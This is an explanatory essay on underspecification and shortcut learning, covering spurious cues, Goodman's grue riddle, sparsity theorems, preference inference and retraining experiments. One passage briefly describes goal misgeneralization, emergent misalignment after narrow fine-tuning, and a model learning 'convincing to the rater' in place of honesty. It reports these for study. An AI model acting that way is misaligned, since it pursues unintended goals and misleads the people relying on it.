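# Underspecification and shortcut learning as evidence that training data leaves concepts undetermined

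## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Underspecification and shortcut learning are two findings about machine learning, the practice of fitting computer programs to examples instead of writing rules for them. Both bear on what such a program does with a case unlike its examples. Suppose developers fit a program to many thousands of photographs that people have labelled "cow" or "not cow". The cows stand on grass, and the other photographs show kitchens, cars, and camels in deserts. The program labels new photographs of the same sort almost perfectly, but a photograph of a cow on a beach is unlike any of its examples.

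A person would label the beach picture without hesitation. The program's answer depends on which rule it learned, and several rules fit the photographs equally well, including "cow", "cow-shaped thing" and "animal on grass". These rules give different answers only for pictures that the collection lacked.

| Photograph | "Cow" | "Cow-shaped thing" | "Animal on grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a pasture | yes | yes | yes |
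| Camel in a desert | no | no | no |
| Cow on a beach | yes | yes | no |
| Plywood cow outside a dairy shop | no | yes | no |
| Horse in a meadow | no | no | yes |

The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reported the labels a commercial image-recognition service gave to three photographs of cows. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows in a pasture. Its top five labels for one seaside picture included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and its labels for another included "mammal" but not "cow". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned the case into a thought experiment about a network that had learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

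### Training, testing and what a test score measures

Researchers often treat a trained model as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and call it a predictor. In a neural network, the usual kind of model here, the rule is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights. A computer runs labelled examples through the formula. The labels, such as "cow", are the only part of the process that refers to cows. The computer measures the error with a loss function, which gives a larger number for a worse answer, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times.

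The examples come from a training distribution, meaning the range of cases and the frequency with which each turns up. Before training, engineers set aside a random portion of the examples, and the predictor's score on that portion is its held-out performance. This check catches memorization, since a program that had merely stored its training pictures would fail it. Formally, a predictor f has the expected error

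R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is an input from the training distribution, Y is its correct label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Averaging ℓ over the held-out examples gives an estimate of R(f). Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when that estimate is valid: the test examples must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and there must be enough of them. A wider conclusion, for instance that the model can recognize animals, needs further assumptions, which the score does not supply.

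In the cow example, suppose two predictors disagree only about beach pictures, which make up a share p of the training distribution. Their error rates on that distribution can differ by at most p. If p is one in a hundred thousand, a test set of ordinary size will probably not distinguish them. If p is zero, no held-out test can, because a larger test set only measures the same average more precisely. Inputs of a kind that is rare or absent in the training distribution are called out-of-distribution, and we can't infer from held-out performance alone how a predictor will handle them. The classical guarantees of learning theory don't cover such inputs either, as Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) point out in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, which connects the problem to Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle of 1946.

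Ordinary inputs can cross that border. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera traps (wildlife cameras triggered by heat or motion) in the American Southwest. It misidentified 19 percent of the animals in pictures taken at the same ten places on other days. At nine new places in the same region, with the same species in similar proportions, it misidentified 41 percent. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rate to 8 percent at the original places and 20 percent at the new ones. The rate still more than doubled at the new places, so the wider scenery cannot be the whole explanation.

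To find out which rule a predictor has learned, we need a stress test, which evaluates the predictor on inputs chosen because the candidate rules give different answers for them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe several designs in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. For the cow classifier, these would mean scoring brown cows and black-and-white cows separately, collecting a new test set at the seaside, or pasting one cow onto many backgrounds and checking whether the label changes.

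Training always returns some predictor, so when several rules fit the data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one is learned. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one such rule over the others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the network's architecture, the loss function, the optimization method and the training data. The data are better kept separate from the other three when the question is what they leave open.

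In their toy case, the training pictures always showed stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these pictures correctly by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain three-layer network learned position, and did no better than guessing once the stars and moons could appear anywhere. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so by design it could not have learned position and would have learned a different rule from the same pictures.

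### Underspecified and structural failures

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. The near-optimal set contains every predictor whose held-out performance is about as good as the best. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because it has infinitely many solutions and gives no reason to prefer any of them. Having many solutions is harmless in itself, since two networks with different weights may give the same output on every picture that anyone will ever take. It becomes a problem when predictors in the near-optimal set disagree on inputs that matter, as "cow" and "animal on grass" do on a picture of a cow on a beach. The intended rule is in the set, but held-out performance gives no reason to choose it over the others.

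Suppose instead that in a fifth of the photographs the fog is so thick that the animal is only a brown smudge. A smudge on grass is more likely to be a cow than a smudge on sand, so a predictor that used only the animal's body would score worse than one that also used the grass. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. The wrong rule now scores better on the data than the right one, instead of equally well.

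Arjovsky and colleagues built an example in which they controlled how well shape and colour predicted the label. They labelled images of handwritten digits "low" (0 to 4) or "high" (5 to 9), then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so that no rule using only the digit's shape could be right more than about 75 percent of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label in 80 percent of one training set and 90 percent of another, but in only 10 percent of the test set. A network with ordinary training reached 87.4 percent accuracy on the training sets and 17.1 percent on the test set. A network that saw the digits in grey scored about 73 percent on both. Anyone who chose the network with the higher accuracy on the training distribution would have chosen the one that failed on the test set.

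This distinction affects how a predictor could be repaired. Where the rules tie, a slight push may be enough to select the intended one without lowering the held-out score. Where they conflict, someone has to accept a lower score or change the data. More photographs from the same meadows help in neither case. If the data force the use of the spurious cue, every training run should show the same defect, whereas a tie allows runs to differ. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by retraining identical models. Runs that score equally but behave differently on new inputs point to underspecification, but agreement between runs doesn't rule it out, because a strong inductive bias could resolve a tie the same way every time.

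Some failures fit neither description. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one feature of the input completely determines the label. A second feature agrees with the label 90 percent of the time and adds no information beyond the first, but its values are ten times as large. The remaining 298 features are noise. A simple linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of those examples correctly, but it classified fewer than 40 percent correctly in data where the second feature agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time.

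This happens because such training drifts towards the solution that separates the two classes by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. A large feature needs only a small weight, and the model can use the noise in the hundred or so exceptions to fit them. The intended rule would have scored perfectly, but the learned model was right on about 90 percent of new cases where the two informative features agreed and about 30 percent where they disagreed, or roughly 84 percent overall in the training proportions. The distribution therefore contained neither a tie nor a conflict. Inductive bias, working on a limited sample, led to a worse rule, and anyone who knew that a perfect score was possible could have found the problem with a held-out test.

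### Where shortcuts fit in

A shortcut is a decision rule, such as "animal on grass", that works on the training distribution but fails elsewhere, in cases where the intended rule would still work. This definition, which follows Geirhos and colleagues, describes how the rule behaves and not why training produced it, so shortcuts can arise from both ties and conflicts. Geirhos and colleagues depict the intended rule as one of the rules that pass the held-out test, alongside the shortcuts. That fits the stars and moons but fits the coloured digits less well, because there the intended rule scores lower than the shortcut.

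Researchers define shortcut learning differently. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses the term only for reliance on a feature that adds information in training but none in deployment, which leaves only the structural case. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found three working definitions in the literature and no agreed formal one. Some researchers count a feature as a shortcut if it fails when the distribution shifts, others if its link to the label is not causal, and others if tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt it.

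A shortcut relies on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. A spurious correlation can be strong, even perfect, and it need not be accidental, since cows really do live on grass. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with land birds and water birds. The water behind a bird is a spurious cue if the task is to classify the bird by its body, but it is the right cue if the task is to classify by habitat. The photographs do not determine which task people had in mind.

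Newer models still show the cow problem, though unevenly. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on 33 kinds of object edited into 20 different backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points on average, but it barely fell for some kinds of object and fell by more than 50 points for others. On ordinary test photographs, they attributed only 9 percent of CLIP's errors to the background and nearly half to confusion between similar categories. Editing flaws may account for part of the drop. Still, the results fit the argument about held-out scores, which would lead one to expect that a model's reliance on background stays mostly hidden until the background changes.

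Models that answer questions about images have a related problem. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to count things in altered versions of familiar subjects, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. The models averaged 17 percent accuracy, and removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21 points. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) tested models and people on pictures that break common expectations. The best model scored about 60 percent, and people scored 96 percent. The questions also cover counting and spatial relations, so weakness at those skills probably explains some of the gap.

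### The question in three parts

Philosophers call the set of cases to which a concept applies, familiar and unfamiliar, its extension. The issue is whether a machine's learned version of a human concept has the extension that people would give it. It divides into three questions:

1. Do the training data fix one rule, at least for the cases that matter?
2. If they do not, do the data and the inductive bias together fix one?
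3. Is that rule the one people would apply?

The answers can differ. The coloured digits single out a rule, but it is the wrong one. The stars and moons fit more than one rule, and the plain network's inductive bias leads it to a wrong one. But a bias could also favour the rule that people use, and then underspecified data would do no harm. So evidence that many rules fit the data is not by itself evidence that a machine will misapply a concept. The comparison with people also works only if people agree with each other. They agree about the cow on the beach, but perhaps less about a cow–bison hybrid.

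The answers matter more for concepts such as harm, consent and honesty. Developers teach these to language models largely through examples and human ratings, which can also fit more than one rule. Most everyday examples of consent fit the rule "said yes", but someone who says yes under pressure or misunderstands the terms has not consented. Likewise, "convincing to the rater" matches "honest" as long as the rater knows the facts, but the two can differ when the rater doesn't. Stress tests are also harder to write for such concepts than for cows because, as Geirhos and colleagues note, people can rarely state the intended rule formally for complex problems.

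Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, use two further terms for failures that may belong to this family. In goal misgeneralization, a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples comes to behave badly more broadly. Such examples fit both the rule "do this particular bad thing" and the rule "behave badly".

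## What theory says data can and cannot determine

The idea that the same evidence can support incompatible rules is much older than machine learning. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. The philosopher Nelson Goodman accepted this and asked what distinguishes the generalizations people treat as reasonable conjectures from those they dismiss, when both fit the same observations equally well. He later called this the new riddle of induction.

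### Grue and the appeal to simplicity

Goodman made his point with an invented word, "grue". *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New* (Norton, 2006) sets out the definition. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. All the emeralds that anyone has examined are green, so they are also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined in 2031 will be blue.

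A preference for simpler rules selects a rule only once there is a vocabulary in which to measure simplicity. Goodman made this point in reply to the objection that "grue" is needlessly complicated because its definition mentions a date. He added the word "bleen", which applies to things examined before 2030 if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, otherwise bleen", so for that person the definition of "green" would mention a date.

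Goodman's own solution was that "green" is entrenched, because people have long used it to make predictions and nobody has used "grue" that way. But *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that excluding grue is not enough, because a solution must cover scientific models in general. Wittgenstein and Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle about what a speaker means by a word.

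Norton disputes how much the symmetry between the two vocabularies proves, because it is perfect only in contrived circumstances, such as when the whole of science is translated into grue-like terms. The two versions of science might then be the same facts in two notations, much as physicists can add a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere without changing the path of any planet. In ordinary circumstances, some facts distinguish green from grue, and a good account of induction can use them. For example, chromium gives emeralds their colour, and chemists have no reason to think that chromium will behave differently in 2030. This is a fair answer to the claim that no method of reasoning could prefer green. But a machine can use such facts only if its other training examples or its design provide them.

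Aaronson and colleagues restate the riddle for an image classifier. Its training photographs show cats and dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in all of them. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The exclusive-or x ⊕ y is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1.

| Picture | Intended rule, x | Combined rule, x ⊕ y |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | cat | cat |
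| Dog, red pixel | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | dog | cat |

The training photographs contain only the first two kinds of picture, so both rules classify all of them correctly. Goodman's reply also applies here. If z stands for x ⊕ y, then x equals z ⊕ y, so the intended rule is the complicated one in a vocabulary that treats z as basic.

Nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail in this way, as Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge. The photographs fit both rules, so they can't be the reason, but the mechanics of training explain part of it. A digital image stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, and pure yellow is pure red with green added. If the corner pixel is pure red throughout training, its green input is always zero. In a plain network, where every input has its own weights, the correction to a first-layer weight is proportional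 to the input, so the errors never change the weights on that green input. Those weights keep their small random starting values, and one such input among many thousands will rarely outweigh the others. This tendency to ignore the pixel is an inductive bias. Whether networks tend to learn simple rules more generally has to be tested by experiment.

### The near-optimal set

D'Amour and colleagues write F for the class of predictors that a model can express and F\* for the near-optimal ones among them. With an explicit tolerance ε, the definition is

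F\* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε },

where R(f) is the expected error, as before, and R_min is its lowest value in F. The evidence settles a new case, in this sense, if every member of F\* gives the same answer to it.

Classifiers with low error on the training distribution cannot disagree much on it. Wherever two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so the share of the distribution on which they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. Two classifiers with 1 percent error each therefore agree on at least 98 percent of the distribution. No comparable limit holds outside it. The set of low-error classifiers also depends on the hypothesis class F, since a richer class may contain more rules that fit. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats what data determine as relative to a class of hypotheses.

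A model needs only two adjustable numbers to have this problem. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who are infectious (I) and those who have recovered. The transmission rate is β, and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. New infections add to I and recoveries subtract from it:

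dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D.

Early in the epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early counts let us estimate that difference but almost nothing else about β and D.

Take one disease with β = 0.6 and D = 2.5, and another with β = 0.3 and D = 10. The growth rates are 0.6 − 0.4 and 0.3 − 0.1, so both grow at 0.2 a day and double about every three and a half days. Their later course depends on R₀ = βD, the number of people whom one infectious person infects while nearly everyone is susceptible. Infections peak when dI/dt is zero, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/R₀. To find the height of the peak, divide the equation for I by the equation for S, which is dS/dt = −β(I/N)S. Time drops out, leaving dI/dS = −1 + N/(R₀S). Integrating from the start, when S is nearly N and I is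 nearly zero, up to the peak gives

share infectious at the peak = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀.

| | β = 0.6, D = 2.5 | β = 0.3, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R₀ | 1.5 | 3 |
| Share infectious at the peak | 6% | 30% |
| Share infected by the end | 58% | 94% |

In a city of a million people, one forecast has about 63,000 people infectious at the same time and the other has about 300,000. A preference for simplicity doesn't help choose between the forecasts, because the same equation describes both diseases, with a different pair of numbers for each.

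The two growth rates are only approximately equal. When 1 percent of the population has caught the disease, they are 0.194 and 0.197, too close to tell apart in ordinary case counts. When 10 percent has caught it, they are 0.14 and 0.17, and the two curves visibly diverge. Data from later in the epidemic would therefore distinguish them, but those data arrive after a forecast would have been most useful.

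D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic for this forecasting task using these same equations, so the model had the right form. They then fitted β and D to the early infections by gradient descent, the usual method of repeated small corrections. The pair they found depended on the starting value of D. Some pairs fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists narrow down D with outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

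Modern networks often have more adjustable numbers than training examples, which leaves far more freedom than the epidemic model has. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple case mathematically, a network with one hidden layer of the form

f(x) = θ · σ(Wx).

The first-layer weights W are random and fixed, σ sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts only the output weights θ. When there are more hidden units than examples, many choices of θ fit the examples exactly. The analysis uses the smallest such θ, which is the one gradient descent reaches when θ starts at zero.

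For very large networks and data sets, any two draws of the random weights W give indistinguishable error on the training distribution, yet the two networks' outputs differ about as much as that equal error allows. Adding one small constant vector to every test input, chosen to harm a particular network, roughly tripled that network's error but hardly affected a network with an independent draw of W. Every network of this kind is vulnerable to shifts in some direction that depends on its random weights and cannot be detected from its held-out error.

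The adversary in this result knows the network's weights. A shift that greatly harmed one network did little harm to another, which suggests that small shifts arising by chance would usually do little harm to either. The result shows that predictors with equal scores can have different weaknesses, but shifts that expose those weaknesses may rarely arise by chance.

### A condition under which rules transfer

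By contrast, Aaronson and colleagues proved a theorem that gives a condition under which every rule that fits the training examples will also work on a new distribution. The theorem applies to k-sparse rules, which depend on at most k of the n features in the input. It also uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is, defined as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Here d denotes the VC dimension of the rules on any fixed set of k features.

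Suppose the true rule f is k-sparse, the learner considers only k-sparse rules, and the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ C · [(d + k log n)/ε] · log(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that gets all the examples right will agree with f on at least a share 1 − ε of a new distribution. The new distribution must match the training distribution on the features that f or h uses, and may differ in any way on the rest. The term k log n is the cost of not knowing in advance which features matter. It is modest, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

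The proof starts from classical learning theory, which guarantees that h and f will rarely disagree on the training distribution. Whether they disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in the new setting, disagreement is exactly as rare there.

The guarantee covers every rule that fits the training data, so the features that any of those rules relies on must match between training and use. The red pixel example shows why matching only the true rule's features is not enough. The intended rule ignores the pixel, and the cats and dogs themselves can look the same in training and in use, but the rule x ⊕ y also fits every training example and fails on every picture with a yellow corner. A learner limited to one feature would never have considered x ⊕ y, just as a learner whose rules about emeralds could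 not mention dates would never have considered grue. Setting the one-feature limit requires someone to know, or guess correctly, that one feature is enough.

The match must also extend to combinations of features. Cow shapes and sand each appeared in the training photographs, but never together, so the condition fails for photographs of cows on a beach if the predictor uses both shape and background.

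A second version of the theorem lets the training and new settings differ, as long as they overlap by a ratio r. This means that every event with at least an ε chance in the new setting had at least r times that chance in training. About 1/r times as many examples are then enough, apart from a logarithmic factor. If r is one tenth, a little over ten times as many are enough. If a substantial share of the new cases take values that never occurred in training, r is zero and no number of examples gives a guarantee.

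A third version drops the assumption that some rule is perfect. Its error bound is

(opt + λ)/r + ε,

where opt is the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves in training and λ is the smallest total of training and new error that a single rule achieves. If one rule is the best in both settings and errs on 5 percent of cases in each, then even with perfect overlap the bound promises only 15 percent error plus ε. The promise also weakens when no single rule suits both settings, because λ is then large.

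These results only partly solve Goodman's problem, because which rules count as sparse depends on what counts as a feature. Aaronson and colleagues assume that a learner perceives the world through distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound. They also prove a version in which the rule depends on a few weighted sums of features, so rotating the coordinates does not affect the result. But an exclusive-or is not a weighted sum, so someone who took x ⊕ y as a basic feature would still count the intended rule as less sparse.

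The gap is larger for unfamiliar cases of the kind that matter for human concepts. The theorem assumes that irrelevant features can change freely while the relevant ones stay fixed. For consent, the relevant features include understanding and pressure, and a new sort of contract or medical procedure can change both. A learner that had found all the right features would then face combinations of values it had never encountered. Two rules could use the same features and agree on every familiar combination but disagree on the new ones.

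Aaronson and colleagues also studied sparsity in census data by training a linear classifier on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, then testing it on Texans. The data had 711 columns, of which 287 came from features the task's designers had selected for predicting income. A penalty on non-zero weights controlled how many columns the classifier used. They measured accuracy as the average of the scores on higher and lower earners.

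| Columns used (average) | Held-out accuracy, California | Accuracy, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The last three rows are nearly equal in California, so for most purposes they belong to the same near-optimal set, but they differ by more than nine points in Texas. Sparsity helped only up to a point, because the eight-column classifier left out useful information and did worse in California. The classifiers with more columns relied on features whose distribution differed more between the states. This is consistent with the theorem but does not test it, because the researchers compared features one at a time and the theorem concerns combinations of features.

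### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Guarantees of this kind always rest on assumptions, as a small example shows. Suppose training has settled everything except the labels of ten new pictures, each of a cat or a dog. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label them. Whatever a learner predicts for a given picture, the prediction is correct in half of these labellings. Averaged over all 1,024, every learner therefore gets five pictures right, the same as tossing a coin.

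No-free-lunch theorems generalize this count. They show that no method does better than any other when performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version for optimization in 1997. Patternless labellings dominate the average because every labelling gets equal weight and the patternless ones far outnumber the orderly ones. Real problems are plainly not an even sample of all possible problems. The theorems show that a learner needs some bias towards the problems it will meet, but not what that bias should be or whether existing learners have it.

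Other impossibility results keep the true rule fixed and vary the distribution of cases. They come from research on domain adaptation, the problem of fitting a model to one distribution so that it works on another. Shai Ben-David and three co-authors published such theorems in 2010. According to Aaronson and colleagues' summary, the theorems show that a model is not guaranteed to transfer unless the two distributions are related in some way.

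Ben-David and others had also found that a model transfers if no rule in the class can separate the two distributions by much. This condition is very demanding. The pixel example violates it completely, because a rule that checks the corner for yellow separates the distributions perfectly. The resulting error bound guarantees nothing, even for a classifier that ignores the corner. The sparsity theorem avoids this problem by disregarding changes in features that neither rule uses, but applying it requires some knowledge of which features those are.

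### Behaviour, simplicity and what a person wants

In the cases so far, the learner had seen too little data. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) instead imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation and wants to work out what that person prefers. A machine meant to help people might have to infer their preferences.

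A person's behaviour can be explained in two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. A planner and reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π. Any reward function meets this condition when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any preferences.

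When someone buys cigarettes every morning and often says they want to stop smoking, people usually conclude that they do want to stop and that habit gets in the way. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that predict the same purchases and remarks.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves the same way whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing |
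| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do, remarks included |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Fails perfectly at every moment |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this no-free-lunch result, unlike most, still holds when the learner favours simpler hypotheses. They measure the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair is a simple step that produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three degenerate pairs can be described by the behaviour plus a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. According to *Practical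 consequences of impossibility of value learning*, the simplest explanations of human behaviour include that people are completely rational, that they are completely anti-rational, and that they have no preferences.

Another rival explanation results if we flip the sign of every reward in the planner-reward pair that people would judge reasonable, and replace the planner with one that flips the signs back before it plans. The behaviour is unchanged and the program is only slightly different in length, but under this explanation the person wants the opposite of what they seemed to want.

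The argument depends on the programming language used to measure length. A language could encode the reasonable pair as a single 0 and give every other pair an extremely long encoding, so the result holds only for languages that express the basic conversions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Goodman made the same point about vocabularies.

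Another weakness is the claim, offered as a conjecture, that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. The evidence for it is that human biases are intricate. Irrelevant numbers, for instance, influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even in one person over time. But a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one. If people's aims and biases produce their behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour might work by representing those aims and biases. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since they would have to contain that program and add to it.

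One answer is that the reasonable pair also has to specify how far each action departs from the person's interests. Unless there is a short way to compute this from the behaviour, the extra information makes the pair longer. Nobody has found such a method, which is some evidence that none exists, but not proof.

The argument from the sign-flipped pair does not depend on the conjecture. The two versions may differ in length by only a few bits, but if each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior weight, ten bits reduce it about a thousandfold. Which version is shorter depends on the description language, so a simplicity prior would favor a preference over its opposite, or the reverse, because of a notational convention.

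A further objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. Physics also splits its account of the world into two parts, the laws and the initial conditions, and it also allows degenerate pairs, such as an empty starting state and a "law" that lists every event in history. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. Preferences that predict identical behaviour are not, because a machine acting on them would buy the smoker cigarettes under one account and withhold them under another. The contrast is less sharp when physicists ask what would have happened under different conditions, since the answer can then depend on how they divide laws from initial conditions.

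In *it is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions*, a commenter objects that the complexity of an interpretation need not match any complexity in the agent. If a brain has identifiable parts that evaluate outcomes and others that plan, looking inside it might reveal a division that can't be seen in behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it concerns an observer who has only behaviour. Even then, someone would have to decide which of the brain's processes count as the person's wishes and which as errors.

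The claim that behaviour alone does not determine preferences is secure, but the stronger claim about simplicity rests partly on a conjecture. People still infer one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

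### Possible failures and probable ones

Training from random initial weights can produce many different predictors, each with some probability. The chance of a mistake on a new case is the total probability of the predictors that get it wrong. That chance can be close to zero even if most of the possible predictors get the case wrong, and close to one even if training could produce a predictor that follows the intended rule. The set of near-optimal predictors doesn't include these probabilities, so it can't determine the chance of a mistake by itself.

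In the census experiment, someone who chose the penalty with the highest held-out accuracy would have ended up with about 449 columns and scored 86.2 percent in Texas, within about half a point of the best result. A different choice among the tied models could have lost much more accuracy.

The sparsity theorem is also difficult to forecast with. Its condition depends on the features of the true rule and on a distribution that may lie in the future, and developers seldom know either. It also requires every rule that fits to transfer, although a developer only needs the rule that training returned to transfer. A system may therefore work well even where no theorem covers it. To estimate how often this happens, researchers have to train real models repeatedly and compare the results.

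## Retraining the same model on the same data

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In neural-network training, it usually sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Researchers can therefore get a new predictor from the same procedure by changing only the seed and keeping the data, code and architecture fixed. They train many predictors this way, confirm that they score nearly equally on held-out data, and compare them on stress tests.

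Underspecification shows up as variation between the copies. A drop in accuracy that they all share could mean only that the new inputs are harder. But if one copy loses 10 points and another loses 40, the data and the fixed parts of the training procedure did not determine how the model treats the new inputs.

D'Amour and colleagues applied this design to image, medical and language models. They compared the spread of stress-test scores with the spread of held-out scores. They also checked whether copies with slightly better held-out scores did better on the stress test, because that would mean the copies were not really equivalent on the held-out data. They then tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

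### Separating real differences from luck

Two equally good copies will rarely get exactly the same score on a finite test set. If each has an even chance of classifying each of 100 hard pictures correctly, one might get 45 right and the other 55. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, to measure how much of the variation between copies is this kind of luck.

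The best and worst copies differed by 1.4 points, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. Jordan then split the test pictures in half. The copies in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their high scores were almost entirely luck. Errors on different pictures were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2 percent of copies classified one picture correctly, and 60.7 percent did so for another. If the errors were fully independent, 21.97 percent of copies would have classified both correctly, and 21.83 percent did.

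This gives a way to subtract the luck. Let V be the variance of the copies' error rates on n test pictures, and let ε_i be the share of copies that misclassify picture i. Independent errors alone would produce a variance of (1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i), so the variance of the copies' true error rates is approximately

[n/(n − 1)] · [V − (1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)].

For CIFAR-10, the estimated standard deviation fell from 0.15 to 0.033 points. Jordan also trained 1,000 copies of a larger network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The estimate was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Real differences between copies were therefore several times larger on the unfamiliar sketches, though still small.

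### Corrupted photographs and unusual scenes

D'Amour and colleagues found larger differences. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all starting from the same weights, pretrained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

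| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Chance cannot explain how much the copies' accuracy varied on pixelated pictures. With 50,000 test pictures, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, but the observed one was 2.4. Ordinary ImageNet scores could not have identified the better copies in advance, because they had no clear correlation with scores on the corrupted pictures. Across models of different designs, by contrast, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures often rises together.

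Still, all the copies shared most of the loss in accuracy. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 points, while the copies mostly differed by only a few points. The shared loss might come from information that pixelation destroyed or from an inductive bias that all the copies had, and retraining can't show which.

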